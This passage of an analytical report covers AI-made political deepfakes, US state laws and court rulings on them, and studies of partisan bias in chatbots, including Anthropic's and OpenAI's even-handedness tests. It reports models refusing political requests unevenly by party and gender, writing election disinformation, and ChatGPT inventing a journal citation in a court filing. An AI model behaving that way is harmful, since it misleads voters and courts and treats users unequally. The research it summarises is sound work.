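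In March 2026 the committee released a fake video of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas. Dale reported for CNN that the fake Talarico spoke into the camera for more than a minute, and that an expert called the video "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later ran his own ad, which showed Talarico rewriting the Book of Genesis to make God nonbinary and drawing in a Bible with crayons. According to Dale Leal, the ad put Talarico's real remarks in an invented scene and showed a notice about AI at the 20-second mark. The crayons suggest a joke, but anyone who stopped watching before then would have missed the notice.

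A rule against invented quotations would do little about the Schumer video, because the words were real. Only the footage is false, and it gives viewers the impression that they have watched him gloat.

Talarico won, and Javaid (2026) reported after the election that the ads had failed to change minds, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. His victory is weak evidence of that, since he might have won by more without the ads, and Republicans lost many races that year for many reasons. It does count against the fear that a realistic fake is enough to defeat a candidate.

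### What the rules would have stopped

We can apply three possible rules to four real ads, assuming that the campaign used a tool with the rule and that the filter worked perfectly. Two of the ads come from Solender's survey of the midterms. One mocked Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator running for re-election in Georgia, for his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup by showing him having beauty treatments. The other showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children in "Kathy Hochul's New York", a reference to the state's Democratic governor.

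| Ad | Ban on depicting candidates | OpenAI's cartoon rule | OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schumer and the shutdown | Allowed, as he was not up for election | Allowed | Probably blocked |
| Talarico's monologue | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Ossoff's beauty treatments | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| The Tooth Fairy | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

None of the four shows interference with voting, so the cartoon rule would not have stopped them. The ban on campaign messaging would probably have stopped them all, including the Tooth Fairy, which could not deceive anyone.

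### How a rule can tilt a race

A ban that names candidates doesn't protect the others. After Biden withdrew in July 2024, a list containing only Biden and Trump would still have covered Biden but not Kamala Harris, until someone added her. Companies can update a list for a presidential race, but they are unlikely to keep one for every seat in Congress. The people left off are usually less famous, and viewers are easier to fool about them.

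A ban on depicting candidates that exempts other sitting officials can also favor the president's party. Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, so users could have shown him saving the economy but could not have shown the Democrats running against his party. His government also spent $3.5 million on ads promoting the administration, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026).

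A president running for re-election is both an official and a candidate. If a filter blocks only scenes that look like campaigning, users can show the president signing a law or visiting flood victims, but they can't show the challenger at a rally. Blocking all generated pictures of both is fairer but still favours the president, who has years of real footage from the job. The challenger has no such footage and may need a generated picture to show voters what a change would look like.

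Bans on mockery mainly protect whoever is in power, because people in office have a record to mock. The Tooth Fairy ad blames a governor for the cost of living, which it could only do to someone who governs. Challengers also depend more on criticism, since they have to give voters a reason to replace the incumbent. A company that suspended political jokes for the last month of a campaign, even jokes about both candidates, would take away that criticism when it matters most.

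Bans on campaign use can favour incumbents who have more money than their challengers. Strategists told The Express Tribune (2026) that AI videos save time and cost little. A well-funded senator who loses access to them can hire a film crew, but a first-time candidate for town council probably can't afford one. A sitting councillor can also have her staff draft press releases about a new playground as government work rather than campaigning.

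A filter that ignored party would also have affected the parties unequally in the midterms. If it had blocked half of the 164 ads in the September count, it would have stopped about 66 Republican ads and 9 Democratic ones. Republicans would have had some reason to feel singled out, even though the filter treated identical requests identically. Democrats could reply that having no filter is lopsided too, since all six politicians whom Solender names as targets of AI attack ads were Democrats.

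Unequal results like these do not by themselves show bias. Even-handedness means giving the same help with matching requests, and a party that makes more restricted requests will get more refusals. But a company could be biased in choosing what to restrict, for example by banning a technique because one party relies on it. A good check is whether the company can justify the rule without mentioning who uses the technique, and would keep the rule if the other party relied on it instead.

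OpenAI's cartoon rule passes the first part of that check. The rule probably affects Trump's supporters more, because he and his allies have made most of the prominent claims of election fraud in recent years. But a fake photo of ballot stuffing misleads voters whichever party shares it.

### When a window should open and close

The Schumer video appeared more than a year before the midterms and the first Talarico monologue about eight months before. OpenAI introduced its cartoon rule two weeks before election day, when people in many states were already voting. An election rule that applies briefly enough to leave political speech mostly alone will miss many of the fakes. To catch them, it would have to apply almost all the time in the United States, which elects a new House of Representatives every two years and holds primaries for months beforehand.

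How long an election rule should last depends on what it restricts. Limits on depicting candidates can end when the polls close, because nobody can change their vote after that. Rules about fake evidence of fraud become more important while officials count votes and certify results. In January 2021, two months after the vote, a crowd that believed Trump's claims of a stolen election attacked the US Capitol. OpenAI's announcement gave no end date for the cartoon rule, and the company would do well to keep it permanently. Few people ever need a realistic fake of ballot stuffing, and a film-maker who does can use actors. Limits on depicting candidates restrict much more legitimate speech, so they should last only a short time if companies have them at all.

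Choosing which countries to cover is harder, because there is nearly always an election somewhere and a worldwide rule would almost always be in force. Companies have concentrated on a few large countries. Both OpenAI and Anthropic planned special voter information for the United States and Brazil in 2026, but OpenAI's cartoon rule came 16 days after the first round of Brazil's election. Some elections also come with little warning, as in 2024, when Britain's prime minister called one six weeks ahead. A head of government who picks the date also knows before anyone else when any restrictions will start.

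The period when election rules apply works better if it depends on which election the picture is about, rather than where the user lives. Foreign operatives are among the people the rules are meant to stop, and they could easily avoid rules based on the user's location. A company should also be careful about which rules it applies abroad. In a country where the president faces no serious opponent, a ban on mocking candidates before the vote would suppress some of the little criticism that remains, while a ban on fake voting instructions would still protect voters.

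## Election deepfake laws and what courts have done with them

A company's election rules bind only the people who use its tools. By August 2026, 31 US states had passed laws that bind people who publish political deepfakes, whichever tool they used. Twenty-nine of these laws were in effect, and federal judges had blocked the other two, California's and Hawaii's, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

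### What the laws contain

Most of the states allow political deepfakes that carry a label. According to WashU Law's *Political Media*, for example, California's AB 2355 requires political committees to put the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" on their ads. A few states ban political deepfakes instead. Minnesota and Texas ban them for a set number of days before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. Minnesota's ban covers a deepfake "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or conduct" that never took place.

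Some states also let people sue over the use of their face or voice, whether or not an election is near. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, gives Montana and Virginia as examples.

Three laws that people have challenged in court show how much the details vary:

| | Minnesota | California AB 2839 | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is shown | Any individual, if the aim is to injure a candidate or influence the result | Candidates, elected officials, election officials, voting equipment | Candidates and parties |
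| Election window | 90 days before an election or party convention, and once absentee voting starts | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | 60 days before voting starts |
| Effect of a label | The text gives labels no special role | Permits satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Permits the ad |
| Who can act | Prosecutors, among others | The government or anyone who received the fake | The state's campaign regulator, and people who sue |
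| Status in late 2026 | In force | Blocked for the people who sued | Blocked for the people who sued |

Minnesota's law also protects people who aren't running for office. A realistic fake of the president endorsing a Senate candidate, or of a neighbour confessing to stuffing ballots for that candidate, could break it. Montana's law would cover these fakes only if they also showed a candidate or a party. Minnesota's law applies to local elections too, so a town council candidate gets the same protection as a candidate for president.

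In most states, according to the Wiley Rein guide, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for the ad, but in Maryland only the state can enforce the law. Penalties range from small fines to prison. A state or local candidate who breaks Minnesota's law forfeits the nomination or office.

These laws mainly target people who distribute a fake. They usually do not cover the company whose model produced it, unless the company also publishes the fake or helps to spread it.

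### The Harris parody and two California laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice said, "I was selected as the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced the video and on 17 September signed two bills that Kohls believed would ban it. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta* that they sued within minutes.

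AB 2839 applied to people who post deepfakes. AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block deceptive content that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*.

On 2 October 2024, Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked California's AB 2839. He found that the law probably restricted too much speech and that its labeling requirement probably compelled speech. The order did not affect the state's other rules on campaign deepfakes, including the requirement that candidates and committees disclose AI in their ads, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). X, the video platform Rumble and the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, also brought challenges.

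Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, for different reasons. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That conflict decided the case, so Mendez did not consider whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment (Mendez, 2025, *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*). He barred California from enforcing it against X and Rumble, and the state agreed not to enforce it against Kohls and the Babylon Bee.

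The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds nine days later, in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Mendez first objected that the law punished fakes that could harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, but not fakes that could help. A critic could not post a realistic fake video of the governor asleep at work, while a supporter could post one of the governor pulling a child from a river. The law also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than ordinary people.

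Because of these distinctions, California had to show that AB 2839 served a compelling interest in the least restrictive way possible. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, citing robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. But he thought California had ignored milder remedies, such as defamation suits, fact-checking and public education. Defamation law requires a victim who has suffered harm, while AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely and let anyone who received a video sue, even over a repost.

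The judge also found the law too vague. He gave the example of an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders. It might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody, the lawyer took no position.

Mendez's argument about milder remedies is the most open to dispute. California's expert said that political deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter. Mendez gave more weight to the plaintiffs' expert, who pointed to Grok and to Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. The Brennan Center's 2026 tests give reason to doubt Grok as a remedy, since most of the chatbots the center asked misjudged its fake images. Defenders of the law can also argue that it left people free to make any political point they liked, as long as they didn't disguise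 it as a real recording.

Mendez found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional, but his order protects only the named plaintiffs. Two months earlier, the US Supreme Court had limited judges' power to issue orders that protect everyone. Other Californians can cite his reasoning if someone sues them, but another judge would not have to follow it.

California appealed in September 2025 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By March 2026, both sides had filed their main briefs, which concern AB 2655. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, argues that the law would replace platforms' editorial judgments with the state's. If the court decides the case on Section 230 alone, it will not settle how far a state can restrict satire.

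### Why the compulsory parody label failed

AB 2839 allowed satire only if it carried a notice that someone had manipulated it "for purposes of satire or parody". The law also set a minimum text size that would have made the notice fill the whole screen on many of Kohls's videos.

California offered to drop the size requirement, but Mendez had other objections. The state would still be dictating words to a comedian, and courts presume that speakers know best what they want to say. If only the label rule survived, it would apply to jokes but not to serious attempts to deceive, which are more dangerous. He concluded that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke".

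The state had also argued that the law did not affect parody, because nobody mistakes a parody for an authentic record. This contradicted its earlier statement that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones. A realistic parody without the label could therefore be illegal even if its maker did not intend to fool anyone.

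In *Hustler v. Falwell*, the magazine had chosen to print a disclaimer in small print under its parody. Satirists can still add labels voluntarily, and a company can require them as a condition of using its model, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. The lighter label for satire in Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act would avoid the problem of label size, but a US court would probably still treat requiring it as compelled speech.

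### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive AI-made ads that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. A first offence could bring 30 days in jail and a second offence could bring a year, according to The Federalist's *In a Big Win for Free Speech, Judge Blocks Hawaii Law* (2026). As in California, a disclaimer in the required format could make the ad legal.

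The Babylon Bee sued over Hawaii's law, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on 30 January 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). She repeated Mendez's line about killing the joke. Joe Biden appointed Park and George W. Bush appointed Mendez, so their agreement is hard to attribute to party. In July, Hawaii passed a replacement that bans deepfakes in ads without the subject's consent. It doesn't single out elections, but a consent rule could let a governor block critical ads unless the rule allows political comment.

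The Montana case involves much less famous politicians. A political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, mailed voters AI-made images of candidates for the legislature. One set showed them holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges, to represent bills the committee said they had supported. Another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, over a vote to raise fuel taxes. The candidates and their allies filed complaints, according to Bartel's lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026).

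Nobody would take the petrol pump picture for a photograph of a real event. The flag pictures are harder to judge, because some voters might believe the candidates posed for them. In August 2026 Montana's campaign regulator nevertheless concluded the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints. He announced this the day before a court hearing, months after the complaints began.

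The law's sponsor argued that it only required disclosure. Judge Susan Watters still found it probably unconstitutional, and on 16 September she stopped the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his committee. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the order let them run the ads they had planned for the general election. The law remained in force for everyone else.

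Montana's law is narrower than California's. The Montana Legislature's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) applies only to people and groups "working in an official election capacity". But it covers fakes meant to injure a candidate's reputation or otherwise deceive voters, so it shares some of AB 2839's bias against criticism. Legislators probably focus on harm because defamation law does, but in these cases that focus has made the laws easier to challenge in court.

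### Minnesota's law is still standing

Kohls also sued in Minnesota with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. They failed to get a preliminary injunction, for reasons that had little to do with free speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) describes the 9 February 2026 decision by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region.

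The judges held that Kohls had no standing to challenge Minnesota's law because it did not threaten him enough. He labels his videos as parody, so a reasonable person would not believe them, and they therefore are not deepfakes under the state's definition. His label had not been enough in California, because AB 2839 required specific wording and formatting.

Franson had standing because her post carried no label and a reasonable person might have believed it. But she had waited 16 months to sue over a law she had voted for. The judges held that this delay justified refusing her a temporary order, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

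The same satirical video was lawful on Kohls's channel but possibly criminal on Franson's, because it no longer carried a label. Minnesota's law punishes only those who know, or reasonably should know, that a video is a deepfake and who intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. Someone who honestly believed the video was real would have a good defence, and a stronger one than someone who knew it was a joke and shared it without saying so to hurt Harris's campaign.

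The state's lawyers filed a statement by Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, arguing that free debate alone could not counter deepfakes. The trial judge excluded the statement because it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had made up.

X challenged the same law in *X Corp. v. Ellison*. In July 2025 the judge put X's constitutional claims on hold while Kohls's appeal was pending. In December she rejected its Section 230 claim for lack of standing, because X had not shown that it was likely to spread deepfakes to influence an election. X had described itself as "agnostic about a user's motivation", according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Minnesota asked the judge to dismiss it again. After more than three years, no court has ruled on whether the state can ban political deepfakes.

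### What a narrower law could cover

Mendez suggested several laws that might survive. A state could ban false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which are easy to check. It could punish falsehoods that actually interfere with or intimidate voters. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only over false statements that the First Amendment does not protect and that actually harmed them.

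The first of these laws would cover a fake recording of the town clerk announcing the wrong election day, but not a realistic fake photo of the challenger's arrest, because the photo contains no information about how to vote. The challenger would have to sue under the third law, which is close to existing defamation law and would rarely produce a verdict before election day. Like OpenAI's cartoon rule, narrow laws therefore protect voting much better than candidates.

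Existing laws also have gaps. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, federal regulators fined the consultant behind them $6 million for using false caller ID, but the rule he broke would not have covered the same recording on social media. A state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

Of the broader rules, a label requirement for professional campaign ads probably has the best chance of surviving a court challenge. It would have to cover flattering ads as well as attacks, exempt ordinary citizens and use a short notice like the one in AB 2355. Voters already expect campaign ads to disclose who paid for them, and a line about AI adds little burden. Even this is uncertain, because Mendez thought compelled disclosures outside commercial advertising have to meet the strictest test.

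### The federal bill

Congress has considered a national rule since 2023, when Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill, which OpenAI has endorsed, would forbid knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made audio or images of federal candidates in order to influence an election or raise money. A Senate committee approved it in May 2024, but the full Senate did not vote on it, and the sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025.

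The bill addresses several of Mendez's objections. It exempts satire and parody without requiring a label, it gives the right to sue to the candidate shown rather than to every viewer, and it does not apply only to fakes that harm someone. It also isn't limited to a set period around an election, so it would have covered the fake Talarico monologue eight months before the vote. It would not cover a president who isn't running again, or anyone on a town council.

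Congress had set no national standard by August 2026, and House Democrats were planning to push for legislation the following year if they won control. The current bill expires with this Congress in early January 2027. The Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress have tried to pass laws overriding state AI rules, according to Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. If they succeeded without setting a national standard, the state election laws could be overridden with nothing to replace them.

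### South Korea, Brazil and India

Countries without the First Amendment have passed much broader rules:

| | South Korea | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act | Resolutions of the electoral court | Election Commission advisories and national internet rules |
| What it bans | Realistic AI-made campaign material in the last 90 days | Deepfake audio or video used to help or harm a candidate | Campaign fakes that misrepresent a person without consent |
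| Label | Required before the 90 days begin | Required on other AI-made campaign material | Required on AI-made campaign material |
| Main sanction | Up to seven years in prison, or a fine | Loss of candidacy or office | Removal within three hours |

South Korea's ban took effect in January 2024. It covers flattering fakes as well as hostile ones, so a candidate cannot use a realistic AI double of himself in the 90 days before an election, even with a label. This avoids the viewpoint discrimination that Mendez saw in California's law, but it forbids more speech. A cartoon of the president asleep remains legal during that period, but a realistic version made for a campaign would be illegal, even if clearly labeled a joke.

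South Korea's election commission acted on 388 deepfakes before the parliamentary election of April 2024 and on more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. It mostly asked platforms to delete them. The increase suggests that the threat of prison does not stop people from making deepfakes, though the commission may also have become better at finding them. The figures don't show how many of the deleted videos were deceptive and how many were jokes.

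In Brazil, a specialised court runs elections and writes detailed rules for them. Its 2024 resolution bans deepfakes of living, dead or invented people used to help or harm a candidate, even if the person depicted gave permission. A winning candidate who breaks the rule can lose the office. For the October 2026 elections, the court also banned publishing new AI-made content that altered the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label, from 72 hours before the vote to 24 hours after it. This short ban is better than a 120-day one because it targets the days when a reply is least likely to reach voters in time.

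India relies more on labels and fast removal. In October 2025 its Election Commission told parties to put labels covering at least a tenth of the visible area on AI-made campaign images, and to remove misleading fakes within three hours of learning about them. These instructions bind parties and candidates. Ordinary users come under the national internet rules, which since February 2026 have required platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. Platforms with so little time have a strong reason to delete a video before considering whether it is satire, especially if it shows a powerful sitting official.

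### What this means for a model developer

A model's developer has to respond to a request before it knows where the picture will appear. A campaign, by contrast, decides what to publish and can check one state's law first. A platform sees the finished video and, in the United States, can often rely on Section 230, an advantage the developer lacks.

The intent requirement in laws like Minnesota's gives developers some protection. If X lacks the required intent when it hosts a user's deepfake, a company that only returns an image to the person who requested it probably does too. Grok's public replies on X are a harder case because xAI is then the publisher as well as the toolmaker. Section 230 may not protect xAI either, since it covers content provided by someone else, and courts have not settled whether a model's output qualifies.

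States have started to regulate toolmakers directly on subjects other than elections. A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 allows fines against companies whose tools let users make nude images of real people. xAI sued five days before that date. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because the company had waited so long to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The case continues, and the judge has not yet decided whether the law is valid. A similar law on depictions of candidates would be harder to defend, because political satire has a value that fake nudes lack.

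MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, expected lawmakers to extend liability for election deepfakes from the people who post them to the companies that make them possible. A duty to mark the origin of images, like the one in California's AI Transparency Act, is easier for a developer to meet than a ban on election deepfakes because it requires no judgment about politics.

Other countries place more responsibility on the tool. India's internet rules require services that generate realistic content to label it and attach lasting information about its origin. Brazil's 2026 rules forbid AI systems from recommending candidates, even when a user asks. South Korea bans making a campaign deepfake as well as sharing one, so a user can break the law just by generating it.

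Building every state's law into a model's filters would be a mistake, because the filters would need the user's state, the date of the next vote and the purpose of the picture, and they would block parody in places where courts have protected it. A developer would do better to refuse false voting instructions everywhere, mark the origin of every realistic image and warn users who request a picture of a candidate that local law may require a label. In countries with broader bans, such as South Korea, the developer can restrict realistic campaign images during the period the law covers and tell users why.

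## Whether text models treat the parties alike

In early February 2023, a Twitter user posted screenshots of two ChatGPT answers. Asked for a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities, ChatGPT replied that it did not write partisan content, but it produced several admiring verses when asked for one about Joe Biden. Elon Musk called the difference a serious concern, and the screenshots became a popular example of political bias in AI.

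The comparison was well designed because the two requests differed only in the name, Biden or Trump, but one pair proves little. ChatGPT's output is partly random, so a request that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. Also, Biden was president and had not yet said he would run again, while Trump had been a declared candidate since November. A rule against promoting candidates could have produced the same two answers even if the company applied it to both parties.

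A tester needs many pairs of prompts to tell bias from chance. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) cites a 2023 study by McGee, which found that limericks written by ChatGPT tended to favour liberal politicians. AI companies have since built much larger tests, though these are mostly about issues rather than people.

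### Anthropic's paired test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a paired-prompt test, which gives a model two requests that are identical except for the political side, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican healthcare policies. The company divided 60 broad subjects, such as abortion and police reform, into 150 topics, each with two opposing positions. It then turned every topic into nine types of task, including persuasive essays, reviews of the evidence, opinions, stories and jokes, which made 1,350 pairs.

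Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, explains how another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades each pair of answers. The grader decides whether answer A is better, answer B is better, or the two are similarly helpful. It judges essays on evidence and persuasiveness, and funny stories on originality and craft. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail that pair.

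The grader is a language model, which gives every possible next word a probability. Anthropic counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives "similar" a probability above 0.5. The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass, so a pair at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99.

The grader also checks each answer separately for refusals and for how far it acknowledges opposing views. A model that hedged heavily on everything could pass the main test by giving both sides the same vague answer.

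To check its grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave other models the same task on a sample of 250 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human graders doing a similar task agreed only 85 percent of the time. These figures overstate the grader's reliability because most pairs pass, and two graders that nearly always choose "similar" will nearly always agree. Anthropic therefore also reported Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.76 for the two Claude models and 0.55 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. A kappa of 0.55 with 92 percent agreement implies that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 would have agreed on about 82 percent of pairs by chance.

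The two companies' graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If ChatGPT had answered the 2023 request for a poem about Trump with a polite paragraph on how opinions of him differ, some graders would likewise have counted that as help and others as a refusal.

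In November 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 on 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94 percent. Anthropic considered these four about equal. GPT-5 passed on 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick on 66 percent. Llama 4 also refused the most requests, at 9 percent, while the Claude models refused 3 to 5 percent and Grok 4 almost none. The Claude scores had barely changed by April 2026, when Anthropic reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

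The comparison between companies is only approximate. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot before each conversation), but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt tells it to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably change the results. Anthropic also wrote the test and supplied the grader, but it published the prompts and grading instructions so others could repeat the test.

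### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI judges each answer separately against a standard of objectivity. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. On immigration, the angriest conservative version describes the country as being invaded, while the angriest liberal one describes border policy as racist. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

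- dismissing the user's political view, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- repeating and amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of a question more fully when the user did not ask for one side
- declining a political question without a good reason

The bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o) at worst, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to show objectivity did not score zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias, but angry ones produced a moderate amount. Angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

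That last result is unusual among the companies' findings because it leans toward one side. It suggests the models more readily joined in with an angry liberal than with an angry conservative. Anthropic's test might miss this, because a model passes if it flatters both sides equally.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual answers show signs of political bias. The figure covers all answers, including ones about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, almost 1 percent of political answers could be biased and the estimate would still be correct. The study also left out answers that rely on web search, which are common when people ask about current officials.

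### What the companies' scores leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI both test how models handle positions on issues. A model could argue both sides of gun control and tax policy equally well and still write warmer biographies of Democratic senators than of Republican ones, or joke only about one party's president.

Anthropic's even-handedness score, like its election results, does not show which side benefits when a model fails. A model that scores 95 percent fails about 67 of the 1,350 pairs, and the same side could get the better answer in all of them. The grader has to choose A or B when it finds a difference, so Anthropic could count how often each side got the better answer, but its headline results do not include that count.

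Equal treatment is also harder to define for people than for issues. If one senator has a fraud conviction and another has a clean record, an accurate model will write more about the first when someone asks about scandals. A grader who expected equally long answers would penalise the model for being accurate. Studies of named politicians have handled this problem in different ways, and some have not addressed it.

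### What happens when the prompt names a politician

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, asked 20 chat models about 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, governors, judges, journalists and leaders of other Western countries. Each model answered 15 neutrally worded requests about each person, such as one for the most important facts about them, which produced about 87,000 answers in total. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer as negative, neutral or positive towards its subject.

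The chat models tended to write more positively about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones, and their tone towards people on the right varied more. The test covered how models describe real people broadly, but it compared everyone on the left with everyone on the right without accounting for what each person had done. Some of the difference could reflect real scandals or the tone of the press coverage the models learned from. The grader could also have been biased.

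Elbouanani and colleagues avoided the first problem by changing only the name. They took 450 sentences from European news reports and inserted the names of 1,319 politicians from many countries into each. One sentence said the person had limited means but had helped to solve a conflict. Seven models then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative about the politician. The wording stayed the same, so an unbiased model should have given the same answer for every name. The researchers repeated the test in six languages and collected almost 25 million answers.

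Inconsistency was measured with entropy, which is zero if all the names in a sentence get the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. Every model was inconsistent in every language. The models read sentences more favourably when the politician named was from the left, centre-left or centre, and less favourably when the politician was from the right or far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in larger models than in smaller ones. Replacing the real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency.

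This result is the best evidence here that a name alone can change a model's judgment. It should directly concern a company that uses a model to sort posts about politicians. But the task was reading rather than writing, so the result doesn't show that the same model would refuse a joke about a socialist and write one about a conservative.

### Biden, Trump and British MPs in 2024

Two studies from 2024 looked at refusals, which is closer to the complaint about the poems. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, asked 18 models about Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. For each topic they asked what the policies were, what good they had done and what harm they had done. They repeated every question ten times and collected 48,600 answers. The average refusal rates were:

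| Question | Biden's policies | Trump's policies |
|---|---|---|
| What are the policies? | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| What are their positive effects? | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| What are their negative effects? | 35.6% | 16.9% |

The models were about twice as likely to refuse criticism of Biden's policies as criticism of Trump's. They also wrote more when criticising Trump's policies (165 words on average, against 144 for Biden's) and when praising Biden's (170 words, against 147 for Trump's).

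The software that counted refusals was also biased. It was more likely to classify an answer about Trump as a refusal, so the researchers replaced both names with letters before running it.

Greater caution about criticising a sitting president could explain why the models refused more of the negative questions about Biden. It gives no obvious reason for refusing more of the positive questions about Trump, so party or personality probably mattered as well. A comparison of Kamala Harris with Trump showed a similar pattern.

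For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write news reports and social media posts containing claims about 50 British members of parliament, such as that an MP had misused campaign funds or been arrested for drug possession. The study used the same claims for all 20 Labour MPs, 20 Conservatives and 10 MPs from other parties.

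Only Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused often. All three refused more often when the target was a Labour MP rather than a Conservative, and when the target was a woman rather than a man. On average, they refused most often for Labour women and least often for Conservative men. Refusing was the right response to the false accusations, so the fault was that the models protected some MPs less well than others. They were also more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one.

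All three models came out while the Conservatives were in government, so extra caution about people in power cannot explain why the models protected Labour more. Together, the American and British results fit a lean to the left better than a lean towards incumbents.

It is not always clear whom a refusal helps. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate Harris's favourability with voters during the 2024 campaign but did estimate Trump's. Whether this helped Harris depends on whether her estimate would have been low or high.

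To find out where the lean comes from, Rozado and Potter's team both tested base models, which have not yet been trained to work as assistants. When Potter and colleagues asked models to choose between Biden and Trump 100 times, Mixtral's base version chose Biden 47 times and its assistant version chose him every time. The later training therefore seems to strengthen the lean, even if nobody intends it to. Rozado warns that base models often write incoherently, which can make their bias look smaller than it is.

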